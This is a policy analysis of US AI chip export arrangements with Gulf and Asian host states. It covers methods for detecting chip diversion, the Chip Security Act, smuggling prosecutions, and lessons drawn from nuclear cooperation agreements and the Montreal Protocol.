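| Security terms | Unnamed "US security standards"; measures against diversion | Security and reporting conditions; government assurances | Malaysian permit rule; US checks on data center customers | License conditions |
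| Ownership terms | G42 and Core42 to become "U.S. companies" or reapply | None published | American parent removes the license requirement, with reporting | None published; the operator is American |
| Investment promised in the US | $1.4 trillion | Almost $1 trillion | $70 billion | None announced |
| Legal form | Framework and US regulation | Memorandum and US licenses | Trade agreement, Malaysian directive and US regulation | Memorandum and US licenses |
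| What is published | Short framework and full US regulation | Summaries and a press release | Trade agreement, directive and US regulation | Memorandum; company announcements |

Among the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, larger investment promises went with better terms, but Armenia does not fit this pattern. The UAE promised investment worth more than two years of its economic output, Saudi Arabia most of one year's, and Malaysia about two months'. Political alignment fits all four cases better, since the UAE helped in a war, Armenia joined a peace process that Trump sponsored, and Malaysia insists on its neutrality. But "alignment" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome after the fact, and it fits Singapore badly.

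The cases offer little support for the idea that better safeguards earn better terms. Malaysia has the most detailed published chip rule of the four host governments, but it also faces the most recent restriction. Safeguards may still help, because Malaysia is a weak test of them. It adopted its rule because Washington already suspected diversion, the rule has a large gap, and Malaysian officials cannot identify the importers. A host with a stricter law and working customs records might have done better.

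The safeguards in the other three countries are mostly unpublished, so outsiders cannot rank them. Saudi Arabia may have accepted tougher inspections than the UAE, or almost none. There are only four main cases and at least as many possible explanations, so comparing the countries cannot separate the effects of money, war, American ownership and good security. A more useful case would be a country with strict, published controls but no large investment promise and no special alliance with Washington. If BIS gave such a country better terms, other governments would have a reason to fund customs inspectors before promising to invest in data centers in the United States.

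## Detecting diversion and responding to a breach

The Malaysian government had to ask the US government who was importing AI chips into Malaysia. US officials know more, but they see much less once the chips leave the airport. After that, they have five main ways to learn whether the chips are where they should be.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | How many chips the company says it holds or has shipped | Chips the company is hiding, or customers that have lied to it |
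| Visits by US officers | Whether the chips are in the building that day | Where they will be next month, or who uses them over a network |
| Customs data | Whether a country imports more servers than its data centers can hold | Goods with false labels, or the final buyer |
| Location checks on the chip | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips that are switched off, or who is using them |
| Tips from insiders | False papers and hidden customers | Whatever nobody inside is willing to reveal |

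### Reports, visits and customs data

Reports cost little and can cover every site, but the company that writes them may have something to hide. They are more useful when officials can compare two of them. If a chipmaker's records show 5,000 chips going to a company whose inventory lists 4,000, the difference needs an explanation. In May 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the Singaporean company Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026).

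An export control officer is a BIS employee posted to an American embassy or consulate to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine and that the goods are at the location listed on the license. In recent years BIS has had roughly a dozen of these officers worldwide and has reported somewhat more than a thousand checks a year. The checks cover all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so the total gives little idea of how often anyone visits an AI data center.

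Customs data can reveal a problem that no company would report. If Taiwan recorded $10 billion of AI server exports to a country whose data centers had room for only half of them, the other half would be in warehouses or somewhere else. But trade statistics group AI servers with other computers, and smugglers lie on customs forms. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

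Insiders are the most likely to expose that kind of trick. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to reward and protect people who report export control violations and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

### An inspection of 35,000 chips

This example is an illustration, not an account of a real inspection. An officer visits a data center that should hold 35,000 chips, the number the Commerce Department approved for both G42 and Humain. One percent of the chips, or 350, are missing, and the gaps are scattered at random. The officer picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip. The chance that all 300 are present is about:

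0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The officer therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap after checking fewer than 1 percent of the chips.

Real losses would probably be concentrated in one rack rather than scattered, because Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 and a thief would find it easier to take a whole rack than to remove single chips from all over the building. If one of the site's roughly 486 racks is gone and the officer checks *n* racks at random, the chance of noticing is *n*/486. A 95 percent chance requires checking about 462 racks. The officer could instead sample about 1,400 serial numbers, but those chips would be spread over about as many racks.

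At that point, the officer might as well count every rack. Two people, each spending two minutes per rack, would finish in about eight hours. They would still need to sample the chips inside, because an operator could fill a rack with older hardware. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity electronically, which is more reliable than a sticker on the case.

A single rack is also a modest loss. It has a total processing performance of 4.3 million, about a third of the threshold for remote access, and costs about $2 million at the price Reuters used for the Gulf approvals. If inspectors only needed to detect the loss of five racks, about 1 percent of the chips, they could do so with 95 percent confidence by checking 219 racks. But losing one rack from each of a hundred sites would add up to 7,200 chips, so a supplier state with many hosts has reason to want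 full counts.

Even a perfect count shows only what is on site that day, so an operator with a month's warning could bring racks back or borrow some from another site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises this objection to a bill that would accept "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, soundly argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. If counts are six months apart, a rack that leaves the day after one count can be gone for half a year before anyone notices. Shortening that gap requires continuous monitoring.

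### Checking a chip's location

One way to monitor chips continuously is to time their replies. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the signed reply arrives within 2 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from a server in Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

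A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it travel faster than light does in fiber. The chip therefore can't look nearer than it is unless the smuggler extracts its key and leaves a copy on a machine at the approved site.

The method works less well near a border. Russia is less than 300 kilometers from Yerevan, so a server in Yerevan would need a reply within about 3 milliseconds to rule out that a chip had crossed into Russia, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. If a chip doesn't reply at all, it could have been stolen, switched off for repair or kept off the internet by the customer, so someone still has to visit the site to find out. The method also doesn't detect remote use, so a chip in the right building passes the test even if a company in Shanghai is renting it.

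Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate which country a chip was in, partly by measuring communication delays. Nvidia described it as an optional service for customers who want to monitor their own machines. The software could help an honest operator find a lost rack, but a smuggler would not install it.

Accounts differ on whether Nvidia could build a mandatory tracking system. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said "of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called mandatory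 tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Both could be partly right, since engineers can know how to build a system that nobody has yet tested on a million chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, would require some form of checking. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

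The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and on-site audits and timed replies would both qualify. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also accepted periodic certificates from American-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips. If the final law includes that option, Microsoft might be able to certify its own inventory in Abu Dhabi, while G42 would need an outside check.

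The bill's duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not clearly cover chips already installed in a host state. The bill also could not be used to turn chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or "geofencing" (software that stops a chip from working outside a set area).

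Host states could also benefit from reliable chip tracking. Supporters say it would let American companies sell to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia without fearing that the chips would go on to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If they are right, BIS could use the technology to take countries off its list of diversion risks, but the parts of the bill described here do not require BIS to do so.

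The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, Senate negotiators planned to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His support improves the bill's chances, but even if Congress passes it in December, Commerce could wait until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

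### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It draws on public sources and uses a probabilistic model, which combines a range of possible values for each unknown quantity.

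The top of the study's range is more than 20 times the bottom, so the median deserves little weight on its own. The study's other arguments better support the claim that large-scale smuggling exists than any particular estimate of its size. China has a long history of smuggling American technology, penalties have been rare, and American chips perform better than those Chinese companies can buy legally.

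If all 140,000 chips were H100s, their total processing performance would be about 2.2 billion, slightly more than that of the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42. That is enough to matter, but only about a fifth of what Chinese companies could be renting abroad in 2026, according to the reports cited by IAPS.

Estimates of chip smuggling into China have risen over time. CNAS (2023) thought Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, and expected larger efforts later. In a newer study, the research group Epoch AI writes that this prediction seems to have come true, citing 2024 investigations by several American newspapers. It adds that the April 2025 license requirement for Nvidia's H20, a chip popular in China, gave smugglers another incentive. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in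 the three months after that change.

None of these figures measures how many chips have disappeared from large, guarded data centers. A trader with a warehouse and a fake customer can divert servers before anyone installs them, which is easier than removing two-ton racks from a site like Stargate UAE. The evidence therefore supports checking resellers and shipments more strongly than it supports adding guards at the largest sites.

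### Prosecutions

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice. The charges make it hard to defend a 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as quoted in an opinion article in CyberScoop.

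One case from March 2026 involves three people and $2.5 billion of AI chips. It appears to be the case against a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the co-founder's indictment gave new urgency to the Chip Security Act. At the price Reuters used for the Gulf approvals, $2.5 billion would buy about 87,000 chips, but the true number may be lower because a server's price also covers other parts.

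The defendants may defeat these charges in court, but at least one earlier case has produced a conviction. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that the Texas company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The guilty plea proves that diversion happens, but not how much of it officials have missed.

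### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's larger customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List.

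| Claim | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| There is a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or will be involved in diversion | BIS's official reason for blacklisting them |
| Megaspeed sent advanced chips to China | Allegation; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and there are no reported charges |
| Someone made false declarations when buying servers | Suspicion that Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 |
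| Apex, one of the other six companies, diverted chips | Denied by Alibaba, which reportedly owns it |

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS does not claim to have proved any diversion. The lack of proof matters because some of Megaspeed's business with Chinese customers may have been legal remote rental, which BIS did not restrict until November 2026. Singapore is investigating offenses under its own law, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, so a conviction there would not necessarily show that anyone broke American export law.

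The United States can also be slow to act, and in this case seventeen months passed between the inspection and the blacklisting. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "commerce has the pen." Prosecutors sometimes have reason to delay a blacklisting to avoid warning a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the inspection at the latest.

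BIS acted only after the case had become a public scandal. The timing doesn't prove that publicity prompted the listing, but a host state would have trouble predicting the next listing from the evidence alone.

### What the United States can do about a breach

| Response | Whom it hurts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next license | A company that needs more chips, such as Humain | No effect on buyers that need no license |
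| Remove a company from an approved list | G42 and Core42, for example | Leaves the delivered chips in place |
| Put a company on the Entity List | The listed company | Its owners can start a new one |
| Prosecute and fine | People and companies with assets in the United States | Suspects may stay abroad |
| Lower the country's status | Every buyer in the country | Damages wider relations, including military ones |
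| Restrict imports from the country | Its exporters | Hurts American customers too |

The usual penalty for a foreign company is being added to the Entity List. BIS reviews license applications for Megaspeed under a presumption of denial, and Stanciuc notes that listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates. According to Akin Gump, BIS warned in May 2025 that it could list foreign companies for training AI models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence programs, even if no one had broken the export rules.

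The scope of the Megaspeed listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says it lacks the usual footnote covering foreign-made goods that contain American technology, according to Pereira's *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS replies that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever the chip was made. BIS seems right about the chips, since the foreign direct product rule for them applies worldwide, but McGuire's objection may still hold for other foreign-made equipment.

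BIS also had to name each affiliate. A broader rule would automatically cover any company at least half owned by listed companies, but BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The suspension began as part of a trade truce with China. For now, Megaspeed's owners could set up a new subsidiary in another host state, and BIS would have to find the subsidiary before listing it.

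The penalties for countries are newer and vaguer. In its November 2026 rule, BIS threatened import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower export control status for countries that "tolerate evasion", but the summary of the rule does not define the phrase. Malaysia shows why a definition is needed, because a government that can't identify its chip importers may be failing to stop evasion without tolerating it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its findings of diversion risk. Without it, Malaysia doesn't know which failing to correct first.

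### Whether the threats are credible

Chips keep working after a breach, and a data center would decline slowly even without spare parts. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded about 220 faults in the chips and their memory in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year. If every such fault destroyed a chip, a site without replacements would still have about three quarters of its chips after three years. Losing access to newer chips would hurt more, because the site would fall behind its competitors.

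Punishing an ally also harms the United States. American companies are supposed to receive most of the UAE's chips, so a ban on shipments to the country would hurt Microsoft and OpenAI as well as G42. Returning the UAE to Country Group D:4 would again restrict American support for Emirati missile and drone programs while both countries face attacks from Iran. A president would be unlikely to accept these consequences over a few missing racks of chips.

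Smaller measures are more believable. American officials held back chip approvals for the UAE for months in 2025, and they could do the same with any buyer that still needs a license. The Emirati government, G42 and Core42 currently do not need one.

The November license requirement for Singapore, a Pax Silica member, is evidence that the United States is willing to restrict chip exports even to partners. The exemption for American-owned buyers limited the cost to American companies. The same approach could make a threat against the UAE more credible, because the United States could stop chips for Emirati-owned sites while still allowing them for American-owned ones.

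### Who decides whether there was a breach

A US government body, the End-User Review Committee, currently decides which companies to add to the Entity List. It includes officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Under its published procedures, it can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A listed company may ask the committee to reconsider. Alibaba has promised to use "all legal avenues" against the listing of Apex, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court.

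The host government has no seat on the committee and no right to see its evidence. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's police took part in the inspection and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said talks with the Americans were continuing, so the host had some influence. That influence depended on good relations and on a police force that Washington was willing to work with.

A dispute between governments would be harder to settle. American officials might find 500 chips missing in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE might reply that an Iranian strike had destroyed them. Unlike nuclear agreements that rely on international inspections, the published framework provides no inspector whose findings both governments have agreed to accept. The UAE could offer evidence and complain through its embassy, but BIS could still change the country's status by publishing a new rule.

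## Treaties that already exchange technology for safeguards

The UAE and the United States already settled most of these points for nuclear technology in a 2009 agreement. It allows American companies to sell reactors and fuel to the UAE, which in return gave up the processes that could most easily produce material for a bomb. The two governments also agreed on who inspects, what each may do after a breach, and how long the duties last.

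Proposals for AI treaties often borrow from the rules for nuclear trade. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a less obvious model, but it covers ordinary commercial goods, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force on March 5, 1970, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), an announcement by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. About 190 states have joined the treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

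Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, under Article IV, every party undertakes to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. According to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Article III also bars suppliers from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. A state that joined therefore had a better claim to imports, and its neighbors took on the same duties if they joined too.

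Article IV gives states only a weak claim to imports, because it doesn't oblige anyone to sell a particular reactor to a particular buyer. The US-UAE framework on AI uses Article IV's verb, "facilitate", for American help with the Abu Dhabi campus. A host state that wants a dependable supply of chips would need a firmer promise, such as a list of conditions under which the supplier must grant a license.

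States can also leave the treaty fairly easily. Under Article X, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, three months is much longer than the three days Malaysian data centers had between the display of the November 2026 chip rule and its start.

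### What the inspectors can and cannot find

A state reports its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the records, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

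An inspectorate for large data centers could be much smaller. If there were a hundred sites, quarterly inspections would mean 400 visits a year. Two people can count the racks at a 35,000-chip site in a day.

The IAEA's original inspections covered only the material a state had declared, which was a serious gap. After Iraq's secret weapons program came to light following the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement under which inspectors can visit places with no declared nuclear material, arrive at short notice and take environmental samples. By June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol.

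Environmental sampling has no good equivalent for chips. Enriching uranium can leave particles that a laboratory finds in a cloth wipe years later, but a server removed from a warehouse after a month leaves no trace. Electricity use and heat would reveal a large hidden data center, but probably not a few hundred servers in an office block.

The IAEA can publicly decline to vouch for a state, which is useful when two governments disagree. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It drew none for the other 15, which had an outdated form of agreement meant for countries with very little nuclear material.

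Inspectors still need access to the sites they monitor. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that for almost a year it had been unable to visit the Iranian facilities damaged in the attacks of June 2025, and that it had lost track of the material there. The unverified material includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The same war could also reach data centers in the Gulf, so an agreement on chips would need a plan for periods when nobody can visit. A gap in chip inspections would do less lasting harm, because an H100 will be obsolete by 2045, when uranium that disappeared in 2025 will still be usable.

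### The UAE's nuclear agreement

The United States adds its own conditions to those of the NPT through "123 agreements", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lists nine requirements. For example, the buyer needs American consent to pass material on, and the United States may demand its exports back if the buyer breaks its safeguards agreement. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, Menton (2026) counts 26 of these agreements in place.

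American control extends to nuclear equipment made abroad, much as it does to chips made in Taiwan. A Korean company built the UAE's reactors, but The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) explains that the design contains substantial American technology, which made a 123 agreement essential.

The UAE first gave up enrichment and reprocessing as national policy, in a March 2008 white paper. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that fuels reactors and some bombs, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. The UAE and the United States signed a first version of the agreement in January 2009, then reopened the text mainly to add an explicit ban on both activities. This change turned the policy into a legally binding obligation, according to the papers that President Obama sent to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives'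 *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009).

The US-UAE nuclear cooperation agreement took effect on December 17, 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009). The two governments had signed a memorandum of understanding on nuclear energy 20 months earlier. A voluntary Emirati promise can therefore become a treaty obligation fairly quickly if both sides want it to.

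#### Breaches, inspections and exit

If either government commits a material violation, the other may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Before acting, it must consider whether the violation was deliberate. If it wasn't, and the offender can correct it, the other government must try to allow a reasonable time for the correction. A government that takes its goods back must pay their fair market value.

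The right of return would suit chips better than reactors, because server racks can be removed by truck, while a reactor that has run for ten years is hard to ship home. At the price Reuters used for the Gulf approvals, the United States would owe the UAE up to $1 billion if it took back 35,000 new GB300s, and much less if it did so a few years later. It could not take back models already trained on the chips.

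The agreement lasts 30 years, but its main controls continue for as long as the equipment or material remains in the UAE, unless both sides agree that it is no longer usable. By contrast, under the rules for validated end users, security conditions on chips lapse when the chips no longer need a license.

The IAEA carries out inspections. If it cannot, American inspectors may do so, and they may access all the places and data they need to account for the material. The UAE may object to individual inspectors but may not unreasonably refuse them. Before acting on a suspected breach of safeguards, the United States must give "due consideration" to whether the IAEA's board has taken measures against the UAE. The IAEA therefore has some influence over whether a breach is found, but does not decide it. The agreement has no compulsory court. The parties negotiate disputes and, if both agree, can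 ask experts such as the IAEA for an opinion.

The United States also accepted an unusual limit on its bargaining. When it decides whether to consent to activities such as reprocessing or the transfer of material, it may not seek "any commercial or economic advantage from withholding consent". The limit doesn't cover all nuclear trade, but it differs sharply from a chip arrangement in which the buyer also promises $1.4 trillion of investment.

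#### The promise of equal terms

The UAE gave up more than its neighbors had, so it wanted protection in case one of them later got a better deal. The United States confirmed that its terms for the UAE would be "no less favorable" than those for any other state in the Middle East without nuclear weapons. If another such state gets better terms, the UAE can ask for details, as far as American law and the other agreement allow, and then for talks about amending its own agreement.

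This right entitles a state to information and talks but does not automatically improve its terms. A similar right would still be worth having for chips, because Saudi Arabia, for instance, can read the UAE's listing in the American regulations but not the promises the UAE made to get it.

An equal-terms clause could also weaken safeguards, because one lenient deal gives every neighbor a reason to renegotiate its own. In principle, this risk should make the supplier more careful about granting exceptions, but the Saudi agreement suggests that it has little effect on the supplier's decisions.

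### Saudi Arabia's looser agreement

The U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed the Saudi 123 agreement in July 2026, along with a separate safeguards agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The talks had taken more than a decade, largely because Saudi Arabia refused to give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol. The United States eventually dropped both demands.

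*The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a critical analysis of the agreement, describes how uranium enrichment could begin in Saudi Arabia. The two countries would first complete a two-year study and then agree in writing. Enrichment with American technology could reach 5 percent, or up to 20 percent after a second study. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

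The IAEA would make extra inspections only at sites where the two countries cooperate, with as little as two hours' notice if its staff were already at the site. The Arms Control Association argues that these inspections would help detect diversion of American material but not a secret program elsewhere in the kingdom. A chip agreement that covered only named data centers would have the same weakness, since a smuggler would keep the chips somewhere else.

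Saudi Arabia also promised the United States that it would work with "qualified suppliers", a category that favors American companies but can include others if both governments agree. This promise may not lead to reactor sales. Supporters of the US-India nuclear agreement expected such sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal was finalized in 2008.

Menton thinks supporters have a point when they call the UAE's terms, the so-called gold standard, a misleading benchmark. Only the UAE's and Taiwan's agreements meet it, and a buyer that finds US terms too strict can turn to China or Russia, which dominate the nuclear market. That argument is weaker for enrichment than for reactors, because neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in supplying enrichment technology to its customers. It is weaker still for advanced chips, at least while Chinese factories can't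 meet demand at home.

The agreement was not yet in force in early December 2026. The administration sent it to Congress on August 24, and it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it, which would in practice take a veto-proof majority. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that it would enter into force later in December. President Trump has also made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, which the text does not require. His administration repeated this condition when it submitted the deal, according to ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026).

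The Saudi agreement looks like a chip bargain in several ways. It has custom safeguards, a commercial promise, an accompanying political demand and two confidential letters, so a binding agreement can also be vague and partly secret. But Congress had time to examine it before it took effect, and the law required the administration to explain the risks. Officials wrote in the unclassified version of that explanation that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Dual-use goods, which include advanced chips, have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department had approved chips for Humain nine months earlier without publishing a comparable assessment.

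### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members, including Russia and China. The members agree on guidelines for which goods to control and what assurances to demand from buyers. These guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export law.

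The Nuclear Suppliers Group prevents buyers from using competition between suppliers to get weaker conditions. In 1992 its members agreed to sell the most important nuclear goods only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. In 2011 they made the Additional Protocol a condition for supplying enrichment and reprocessing technology. States without the protocol can qualify instead through suitable arrangements with the IAEA, such as a regional system.

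NSG members can depart from the rules when a large sale or an important ally is at stake. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition at the urging of the United States. The Arms Control Association thinks the Saudi agreement departs from the 2011 guidelines. The United States could reply that the IAEA will carry out the new bilateral inspections, which might satisfy the alternative in those guidelines, and no tribunal can settle the disagreement.

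A similar group for chips could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply most of the essential designs, machines, memory and manufacturing. They could agree on one published list of assurances and, because chip technology changes quickly, revise it every year without asking parliaments to ratify each change.

The United States has less need today for a chip suppliers' group like the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), because it can already control advanced chips from Taiwan through its own export law. The immediate benefit would go to host states, which would face one known standard instead of negotiating separately with Washington. They would have no right to enforce it, though, because suppliers would make the promises to one another. The United States would have more reason to want a group if Chinese companies began to export large numbers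 of advanced chips. China joined the NSG in 2004, after it had become a supplier, so it might eventually accept a common standard for chips too. But it has little reason to endorse one that exists mainly to keep chips away from it.

### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

The Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. It took effect on January 1, 1989, and now has 198 parties.

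| Provision | What it requires or allows | Reason to join |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: trade with non-parties | Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993 | Outsiders lost suppliers and customers |
| Article 5: delayed duties | Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten more years to comply | Poorer countries could keep using the chemicals while they adapted |
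| Article 4B: licensing | Parties must license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals | Customs officers could spot illegal shipments |
| Article 10: the fund | Richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries | New equipment and training cost the recipient less |

The trade ban also had a sensible exception, which let a state outside the treaty keep trading if the parties found that it was following the same rules and had submitted the data to prove it. A chip agreement could make the same exception for a host state whose government wanted to meet the standard but could not sign for political reasons.

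Rich countries had to stop producing and importing most CFCs by 1996, but the grace period gave developing countries until 2010. Such a long delay would make less sense for guarding chips, since a host that waited ten years to check exports could lose several generations of hardware. A year or two to pass a customs law, with smaller chip shipments until then, would be more suitable.

Money mattered most for the largest developing countries. When the parties created the fund in 1990, they planned $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if countries such as China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. If the money or technology falls short, a developing country can tell the other parties that it is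 unable to comply, and they cannot begin proceedings against it while they decide how to respond.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for their own inspectors. A fund would help poorer hosts such as Armenia, and perhaps countries that handle many shipments but profit little from data centers. In current chip deals, by contrast, the promised investments go from host to supplier.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol added the licensing provision in 1997, after smugglers had begun selling CFCs in countries that were phasing them out, and it took effect in 1999. Licensing is the easiest part of the treaty to copy for chips. If both the exporting and the importing country license each shipment, officials can compare the two sets of records and ask about any differences. Malaysia would then have its own list of chip importers.

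The Montreal Protocol also had two advantages that an agreement on chips would lack. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and every country suffers from a damaged ozone layer, whereas a host state may not feel harmed if some of its chips end up in China. Atmospheric measurements can also reveal violations of the Protocol, though they can't detect the training of an AI model. In 2018, for example, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

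### Which features carry over to chips

| Feature | Use for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Controls that outlast the agreement | Useful, if they end when the chips are obsolete |
| Return of goods after a breach | Possible for racks, not for trained models |
| Equal terms for neighbors | Useful only if the supplier discloses the terms |
| Licenses for both imports and exports | Easy to copy |
| Trade limits on non-members | Depend on all major suppliers taking part |
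| Physical inventories | Find missing chips, not remote users |
| A ten-year delay | Too long |
| Environmental detection | No real equivalent |

Any agreement on chips would need a faster way to update its thresholds. The nuclear agreement with the UAE defines highly enriched uranium as uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, which will mean the same thing in 2039, but computing thresholds become outdated quickly. Between the H100 and the GB300, released about three years apart, eight-bit speed rose about 2.5 times. If that pace continued for nine more years, the number of the newest chips needed to reach the remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP would fall from 200 to about a dozen.

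Parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts to chemicals it already controls without a new ratification, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The change binds all parties about six months after they are notified. A chip agreement could put its TPP limits in an annex that its parties adjust in the same way.

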